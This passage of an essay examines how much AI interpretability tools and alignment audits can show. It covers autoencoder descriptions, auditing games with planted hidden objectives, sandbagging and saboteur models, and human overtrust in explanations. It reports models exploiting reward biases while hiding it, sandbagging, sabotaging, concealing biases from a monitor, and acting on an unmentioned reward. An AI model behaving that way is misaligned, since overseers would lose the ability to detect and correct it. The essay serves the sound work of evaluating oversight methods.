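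To study how often the descriptions are false, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the claims that the descriptions made about the text and checked them against it. In one example, the text concerned Korean historical records, and a description included the false claim that it referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Errors usually followed this pattern, with the right subject but an invented detail. Most false claims had some connection to the text, and claims about themes were more often true than claims about specific details such as quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

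More training made the rebuilt activations more accurate but did not reduce the invented details in the descriptions, possibly because an invented detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still points towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims from the descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one, and losing a false claim related to the text harmed it more than losing an unrelated false claim. These average differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

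All these findings concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. A description may also include claims that the model suspects a test or expects a reward, and there is no text to check these against. Themes may be more reliable than details in these claims too, but the experiment doesn't show it.

Researchers have confirmed some claims of this kind by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In every one, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. If the autoencoder had been naming languages at random, the others should have appeared too. The researchers later found faulty training data that would explain the behaviour.

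In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the model's activations to match, as they had when they changed the rabbit to a mouse. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random change, which is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the answer. However, the test used one artificial prompt, and small changes to its wording altered how often the model gave even numbers. The experiment also did not appear to work on the public version of Opus 4.6.

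## How much a clean inspection result can show

A developer that cannot rule out every dangerous mechanism can still treat a failed search for one as evidence. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, described this idea to VentureBeat for its 2025 report *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The company would give a new model to people who are very good at finding hidden goals, and "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". How much assurance this provides depends on how likely those people are to find a hidden goal when one exists.

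### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Let *p* be the probability, before the inspection, that a model has a hidden defect. The inspection's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of defective models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. A model can pass because it is defective and the inspection missed the defect, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or because it is sound and raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The probability that a model is defective although it passed is therefore

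*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are defective, so *p* is 0.10, and that the false-positive rate *f* is 0.05. An inspection with a sensitivity of 0.5 passes 50 of the defective models and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so about 5.5% of the 905 models that pass are defective. A reader who assumes that the sensitivity is 0.95 expects only five defective models to pass, and so believes that about 0.6% of the passing models are defective. The reader's logic is sound, but the wrong sensitivity creates false confidence, because it makes the risk seem roughly a tenth of what it is.

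| Sensitivity | Defective models that pass, out of 100 | Probability of a defect after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 10.0% |
| 0.15 | 85 | 9.0% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |

When the sensitivity is 0.05, the inspection flags defective and sound models equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the probability of a defect. An alarm can be much more informative than a clean result. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the inspection flags 50 of 100 defective models and 45 of 900 sound ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 53%. A tool can therefore be worth using to look for faults even if it is too weak for a clean result to be reassuring.

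### Auditing games

Nobody knows which real models have hidden defects, so we can't count how many defects an inspection missed. Researchers instead test inspections on models with defects they planted. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a defect, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, then trained it to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to find this hidden objective. The three that had the model's parameters and samples of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

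All the teams examined the same model, so three successes in four attempts can't be read as a sensitivity of 75%. The game also doesn't separate the value of looking inside the model from the value of reading its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents later won the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents that had planted the flaw. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for those documents.

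People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and a system that pooled many agents' findings won 42%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had developed the agent on the same game.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the game again, with a different agent and no access to the training data. Agents with the autoencoders won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoders raised the win rate at least fourfold, but agents using them still lost more than 80% of games. If a real audit had a sensitivity of 15%, a clean result would lower a 10% risk only to about 9%.

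That figure probably doesn't suit a real audit, though. To win, an agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. An agent that reported the chocolate and other oddities without finding the motive lost, even though it would hardly have declared the model sound. The autoencoders helped agents connect the oddities to the motive but did not significantly increase the number of oddities they found.

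Newer benchmarks test many defects. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although with one kind of training they helped the agent detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1.

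The agent could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. A real auditor with ten suspicions has no one to tell them which is correct. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the results.

Auditing games that include sound models have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to say which of five models were sandbagging (hiding their abilities during tests). The people who trained the models tried to defeat the auditors, and gave the honest models odd habits as a distraction. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, and passed only the other sandbagger.

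Anthropic's auditors did far better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A researcher working with an automated agent caught all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company, and did not wrongly accuse either of two benign models. The agent's reports and scores alone exposed only one saboteur. The test was easier than the sandbagging game because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and the decisive evidence came from transcripts of their behaviour. With only three saboteurs, an audit that catches half of such models would still catch all of them one time in eight.

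### Planted defects and natural ones

Sensitivity measured on planted defects applies to real ones only if both are equally easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much detection depends on the way a defect is planted. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then examined the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

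An investigator using the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time when the researchers had trained it in directly. The rate fell to 16.3% for "student" models, which learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of a quirky model from a different family. It was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real defect might arise. One possible reason for the lower rates is that the texts usually used to train in a quirk have an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the activations. Most of the stronger results also depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and auditors of a new frontier model often have no such version.

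Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar spread in larger models. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With the prior and false-alarm rate used above, a clean result would leave a 5.4% risk at the higher success rate and an 8.3% risk at the lower. Since nobody knows which type a future model's defects will resemble, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built on one kind of training may create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

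Planting a defect can also change the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model must reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the models it stands in for. Its review of earlier work lists only one measurement as reported for the 2025 game, the rate of the target behaviour. It does not list others, such as whether the model's activations still looked natural.

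In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on natural behaviour. They searched ordinary conversations for surprising replies and edited the prompts to find the causes. Google's Gemma model, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles had all helped agents find planted flaws, but none of them made these predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone did.

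This result shows that success on planted flaws may not generalise, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden defect. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other.

Even collecting natural examples of deception is hard. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply be reacting to the name, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A detector could catch both models and still miss one that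 deceives in order to change what someone believes.

Researchers can partly check for one natural property, the suspicion of being tested, because models sometimes state it. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, natural language autoencoders detected this suspicion in a smaller share of transcripts than the model stated it in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had read the activations at only 50 random tokens from replies thousands of tokens long. If a suspicion were detectable at 20 tokens out of 4,000, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 22% of the time. But even the autoencoders' descriptions of tokens right beside the stated suspicion did not mention it, so sampling was not the whole problem.

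### Why variance explained is not a detection rate

The natural language autoencoders in that study captured 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations. It is tempting to read this as "the tool sees 60% to 80% of what the model is thinking", and from there to assume that it would catch 60% to 80% of hidden defects. If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *h̄* the average activation, the measure is

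1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

Both averages are taken over activations from a large body of mostly ordinary text. The measure therefore gives most weight to whatever makes activations differ most, whether or not it matters for safety. The calculation includes no defective models, so it doesn't measure how often an inspection would detect one. If a hidden goal accounts for a thousandth of the variance, an autoencoder that never captures the goal could score 0.8 while one that always captures it scores 0.6.

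The experiments show that an autoencoder's score, which measures how much variance it captures, is only loosely related to how informative its descriptions are. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 captured less variance than those for two smaller Claude models but did best of the three on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information, although differences between the models make the comparison uncertain. The first stage of training typically brings an autoencoder's score to 0.3 or 0.4. Later training raised the scores to 0.6 or more, but it improved the Opus autoencoder's accuracy on one of the five tests only from 83% to 86%. In some early experiments that skipped the first stage, the score rose while the descriptions degenerated into garbled text, which the reconstructor could evidently use but which would have told a human auditor nothing.

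### Training against a detector

A developer with a detector may be tempted to use it in training, by penalising the model whenever the detector raises an alarm. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the detector misses. If the behaviour continues undetected, the alarms stop and the detector's sensitivity falls, but anyone who relies on the old sensitivity estimate will think the model has improved.

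Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which preserved the bias without triggering the penalty. The monitor checked text, but a penalty based on activations would create the same incentive to hide the bias.

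Training a model to pass one check may also weaken others. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train models not to confess their hidden behaviours when asked. In models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder method. After the stronger method, which penalised confessions directly, agents with these tools did 3.5 percentage points worse than agents without them. Neither method penalised anything in the models' activations.

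In the earlier example, an inspection flags 50 of 100 defective models and 45 of 900 sound ones. Suppose the developer trains all 95 flagged models against the detector until they pass, and this removes half of the 50 defects and hides the rest. All 1,000 models now pass, and 75 of them are defective. The training has reduced the number of defective models from 100 to 75, but it has raised the chance that a model with a clean result is defective from 5.5% to 7.5%.

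### Combining weak checks

Defenders of interpretability can reply that no single check needs to be very sensitive. Smith and colleagues, despite their doubts about measurement, think that a deception detector with any signal at all could help reduce risk. If several checks miss defects independently, the probability that they all miss a defect is the product of their individual miss rates. Three independent checks with a sensitivity of 0.5 miss only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of defects. With the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, a model that passes all three has a 1.6% chance of being defective, compared with 5.5% after one check. But using more checks also produces more false alarms, and about 14% of sound models would fail at least one of the three.

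Additional checks reduce the risk less if they tend to miss the same defects. If all three checks always give the same verdict, the second and third add nothing and the risk stays at 5.5%. In a milder case, half of all defects are easy and each check catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each check catches 10%. Each check still has an average sensitivity of 0.5, but three together miss 36.5% of defects, nearly all of them hard ones, and a model that passes all three has a 4.5% chance of being defective. Multiplying the average miss rates would greatly understate the risk, since even ten clean results leave it at 3.1%, about the same as two independent checks would.

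*AuditBench* has evidence of both patterns. The agent did slightly worse overall when it received results from Petri, a program that stages long test conversations, but it found different defects. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Pooling findings from runs with and without Petri would probably catch more than either set alone. On the hardest type of model, however, no tool improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that some defects are hard to detect with any available method.

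Repeating one method is a particularly weak way to combine checks. In the 2025 agent tests, pooling many runs raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. If the runs had been independent and pooling had lost no correct answers, four runs would have been enough to reach 42%, and ten would have reached 75%. Anthropic reported that single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and more runs of the same agent may repeat this. A developer that wants credit for several checks could run them all on the same models with planted defects and count the defects that every check missed.

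## Evidence that explanation tools make experts overconfident

The argument about false confidence depends on its second premise, that people take interpretability findings to show more than they do, because a weak check does little harm if everyone knows it is weak. Researchers have tested similar claims for years, mostly with older tools such as SHAP and with models far simpler than a chatbot. In many of these experiments, people accepted explanations too readily, but in some the explanations made people more suspicious of a faulty model.

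### Trust in the tool, trust in the model and correct reliance

People who use an explanation tool may trust the tool, trust the model it explains, or rely on the model's advice, and any of these can rise without the others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, follows earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. People rely on a model correctly when they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice.

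A bank's model might wrongly predict that an applicant will default, and a SHAP chart might show that the prediction rests mainly on her postcode. A loan officer who trusts the chart may therefore trust the model less and approve the loan. His colleague may distrust the chart because she can't understand it, but still reject the application because she always goes along with the model. Only the officer who trusted the chart relied on the model correctly.

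People can also trust a model without any explanation. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and argues that testing how a model behaves is enough to establish trust. People who are given an explanation also have to decide whether to trust it.

False confidence means trusting a model too much, so evidence that people like a tool doesn't establish it. People's attitudes toward a model can also differ from how they use it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the evidence behind a language model's answers about research papers. They trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but the researchers found no significant change in how much participants relied on its answers. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

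### Practitioners with ready-made charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalized additive model, which has readable curves, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model. The researchers had built in six problems that practitioners meet in their work. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in income at 38.

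On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 realised that a model of 1994 incomes might not work today. Only four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. One participant who saw the spike at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

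The participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The difference between this rating and the 2.5 problems doesn't prove they were overconfident, because someone can read a chart correctly and still miss what it implies about the data. Everyone used a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped or hindered.

The researchers then surveyed 197 practitioners, using the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. However, people who felt more confident in their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately.

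About half of those surveyed saw scrambled charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important facts about a person appeared to be the most important. The scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, which suggests that a professional-looking chart was not enough to reassure them. But it did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across the survey, about two-thirds gave a rating above neutral, and most of them relied on intuition from past work rather than on careful study of the charts.

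*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison in an experiment on 119 practitioners with similar census data. One group worked without interpretability tools. Two groups had static charts, from either a generalized additive model or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards made by Microsoft and Google. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The group without tools got 59% right, while the other four groups got between 41% and 44%. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%, almost as high as the groups with tools.

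The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People with tools spent less than five minutes on the questions on average, while those without spent almost 20. The researchers had hoped the dashboards would encourage more careful thought, but the dashboards took more effort than the static charts and didn't improve the answers.

However, the group without tools had some access to explanations. They could write their own code to produce charts, and each question came with an optional hint, some of which led to the kind of chart other groups saw from the start. This group used about three of the five hints, twice as many as the groups with static charts. The experiment therefore compares people who had to work for an explanation with people who were given one. It is good evidence that ready-made explanations can make practitioners careless,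 but weaker evidence that explanations themselves do harm.

It also has the most direct evidence of overconfidence among practitioners. Practitioners without explanation tools were less sure of their answers and more cautious about using the model in the real world, even though they were right more often. Across all groups, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate. The correlation was weak (−0.25), and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

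The two studies had different results on whether experience helps. In the 2020 survey, more experienced practitioners and those who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not stop people from satisficing, though those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that seemed most obvious from the charts.

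### Seeing a model's formula

A chart may mislead people because they misread it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) largely avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to print on the screen. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. One version used two facts about the apartment, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. Another used eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula.

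People who saw the two-part formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the eight-part formula were the worst, so seeing a model's workings helped only when the workings were simple. The people who understood the model best still followed its predictions no more closely than people who could not see the formula. On ordinary apartments, nearly everyone would have been more accurate on average by copying the model.

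The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People should have departed from the model in this case, but those who could see the formula stayed closer to its prediction than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to suit the rest of the United States, found the same thing.

Two further experiments showed how to prevent this. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, a message warned some participants that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among them. The researchers think the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

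Measuring trust alone would have been misleading here. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-part formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-part version, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

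The researchers used the formula to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments around that weakness. The formula helped people looking for a fault, even though it distracted people trying to price an apartment. An interpretability researcher auditing a model is also looking for faults, while an official or customer who reads about the audit is usually doing something closer to pricing an apartment.

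### Looking for unknown faults

An auditor often has to find a fault without knowing what kind of fault it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models that had learned shortcuts. They added an irrelevant feature, such as a text tag or a pattern of stripes, to the training images of one category, and the model learned to use that feature to identify the category.

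The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw only the model's predictions. The rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a map of the pixels that mattered most, a list of the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts.

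People who did not know about the shortcuts and saw no explanations gave sound and faulty models the same median rating, 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation, the median for faulty models fell to 3. The median for sound models stayed at 4 with pixel maps and TCAV but fell to 3 with the list of training images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective, because participants never firmly rejected a faulty model. That is a fair judgment of how well the explanations help people catch faults, but the explanations did not create false confidence. They made people less willing to recommend a faulty model, and pixel maps and TCAV did so without lowering the median rating of sound models.

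Among participants who knew what to look for, TCAV lowered the median for faulty models to 2, while the other two methods left it at 3. Like a probe for deception, TCAV can test only a concept someone has thought to name, so it is most useful to a person who already suspects the right thing.

The explanations themselves were also unreliable. With models that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the pixel maps tended to highlight a hospital tag even when the model did not use it, and were poor at revealing when a model relied on a blurred background. A user could therefore read the maps carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score these methods but doesn't test whether people notice what they reveal.

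There is less evidence on text models. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which people edited hotel reviews to make BERT less sure whether each one was positive or negative, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. This requires some grasp of what BERT responds to. Two popular methods for highlighting influential words did not help participants. They did better with a simple model trained to imitate BERT, because it gave each word the same weight in every review.

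### Explanations written by language models

Most people now encounter AI explanations as text from a chatbot. This text is part of the model's output, so studying it is not strictly interpretability research. But natural language autoencoders also produce fluent prose about a model's thoughts, and readers may respond to it much as they do to a chatbot's explanations.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Adding sources reduced reliance on the wrong answers. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that other experimenters have found that citations may increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

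In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people with a high-school education difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The five groups of 25 people differed in what they saw beside the answer.

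| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures for the full reasoning don't support this, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only by four percentage points. Each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain both that increase and the seven-point advantage of showing arguments on both sides.

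The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the answers already existed, so they contained no record of how DeepSeek R1 had worked. A company that chose its explanations by asking users which were most helpful would have picked the one-sided ones.

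An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to read a model's reasoning about a moral question paired with a picture. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Readers reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the cases where there was none.

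These results matter for interpretability because a partial finding has something missing by definition. Contradictions and invented details lowered readers' trust in the model from 3.2 to about 2.3 on a seven-point scale, while a missing step lowered it only to 2.9. Readers responded least to the kind of flaw that a partial account is most likely to have. Confident wording made them less likely to report an error but did not change their reported trust in the model, so a survey measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

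Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance. Kaur and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this in a maze experiment that varied the rewards for good performance and the difficulty of the explanations. Mazes are a favourable case because anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, whereas an account of a language model's activations is harder to check.

### Interpretability researchers at AI labs

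None of these experiments recruited interpretability researchers at AI labs, who are probably harder to mislead than most of the participants. These researchers often know how a tool fails because they built it. They can also spend weeks on a model and check one method against another. The 2020 survey gives some reason to think this kind of skill makes people more cautious.

Other differences could make overconfidence more likely. The practitioners in the census studies could compare a chart with a table of ordinary facts about people, such as their age and education. Researchers have no such table for the features of a language model, so they may never find out that they have misread one. The practitioners in the experiments also gained nothing from a favourable verdict, whereas lab researchers work for companies that want to release their models, although they can also build a reputation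 by exposing a hidden flaw.

The finding most likely to carry over is that people struggle to find a fault when they don't know what it looks like. That difficulty depends more on the task than on who does it, and the auditor of a new model faces the same task as the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues didn't tell what fault to look for.

The auditing games come closest to testing professional researchers, but they measured whether auditors found a defect, not how confident they were. Auditors in the sandbagging game also accused honest models, so their errors were not always falsely reassuring. Segerie knew the field and was still overconfident about his own work on induction heads, but this is only one person's account.

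Executives and officials are more like the participants in these experiments than lab researchers are, because they receive finished explanations and have little time to check them. The evidence on how they would decide is mixed. Practitioners with ready-made charts were less cautious about using a model than those without, but people who saw explanations of a faulty image model were less willing to recommend it. Neither experiment involved a finding about the inside of a language model.

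A direct test would not be hard to design. Experimenters could give lab researchers a set of models, some with planted defects, and ask them before and after they used their tools how likely each model was to be defective. If the researchers' confidence was justified, about one in ten of the models they gave a 10% chance of being defective would turn out to be so. As in the 2020 survey, some researchers could receive scrambled results, to see whether their confidence rose anyway. Executives could then read the researchers' reports and make the same estimates, which would show how much confidence the reports added and whether it was justified.

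## Microscopes, brain scans and biology as descriptions of interpretability

Few executives or officials will study an attribution graph. They are more likely to hear that researchers have built a microscope for AI, that an MRI scan for models is on the way, or that a company can tell what its model is thinking. These descriptions affect what people believe a finding shows, and each is partly accurate and partly misleading.

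### The microscope

In March 2025 Anthropic published two technical papers on attribution graphs and a post for general readers. The post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls the method a kind of "AI microscope" and describes what it revealed in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. If someone asks how it did the sum, its answer describes carrying the one, the method taught in school.

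Like an early microscope, the method can reveal things researchers weren't looking for. The researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes, but found that it could choose the rhyming word before starting the line. They could have found this with a probe only if someone had already thought to test for it.

The microscope comparison is less accurate about what the viewer sees, because a microscope shows the specimen itself, while an attribution graph shows a substitute for the model. In the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), researchers train features to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each token, then replace those parts with the features. For each prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add a correction that makes the substitute's output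 match the original's exactly. The substitute may still reach that output by a different route, so the researchers also alter the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Without the corrections, the substitute matches the original model much less closely. The best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on a sample that left out tokens the original predicted wrongly and tokens that were easy to predict. The best substitute for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one example graph, the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The rest came from "error nodes", which represent what the features failed to reproduce.

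Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures how often they were satisfied with an explanation of a single response, not how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku they understand. Even for those prompts, the discoveries they describe cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

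Some of the failures are obvious from the graph. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Other graphs look tidy but don't explain the answer. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945, and the graph attributed this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". Haiku identified B as the right option through attention patterns, which the method copied without explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain them.

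The post for general readers acknowledges that the microscope captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. But the post leaves out the estimate that researchers get a satisfying insight for only one prompt in four. It also says that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", while the paper reports finding planned words in only about half the poems.

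Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are for audits. They say that finding no problems in a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because the methods could easily have missed something.

### The MRI scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the field's goal as the equivalent of "a highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal how a model works. He imagines a check-up that would probably catch any tendency to deceive people or seek power, followed by treatment and another scan. He expects this within five to ten years, and considers present methods too undeveloped for governments to require companies to use them yet. He once writes of "the MRI of interpretability" as if it already existed, when he explains how researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature.

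A medical scan is useful because researchers have compared its results with what was in patients' bodies. Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multi-parametric MRI and TRUS Biopsy in Prostate Cancer*, studied 576 men who had an MRI scan and then a biopsy that sampled the whole prostate every five millimetres. The scan detected 93% of the clinically significant cancers, but it also flagged 59% of the men who did not have one. About 40% of all the men had a significant cancer, compared with about 11% of those whose scan was negative. A real MRI scan is less revealing than the metaphor suggests, but doctors know roughly how far to trust it. Interpretability has no equivalent of that biopsy, because tests on planted defects don't show how often a tool would catch natural ones.

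The phrase "brain scan" also suggests functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are active. Inferring a mental process from an active region is risky. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, Poldrack (2006) calculated that if an observer starts with even odds that a person is doing something involving language, seeing activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, raises the probability only to 69%, because other tasks activate the region too. Interpreting features carries the same risk. The feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "treacherous turns" also responded to complaints about advertising. However, the comparison understates what AI researchers can measure, since they can record each activation, while a brain scanner averages over huge numbers of neurons.

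The medical comparison is most misleading when applied to treatment. A developer who trains a model until its scan is clean may teach it to hide the problem, whereas a tumour doesn't learn to look healthy from being scanned. Amodei makes a similar point in a footnote, advising developers to be very hesitant to train on interpretability results and not to consult the scan too often during a single training run.

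### Biology

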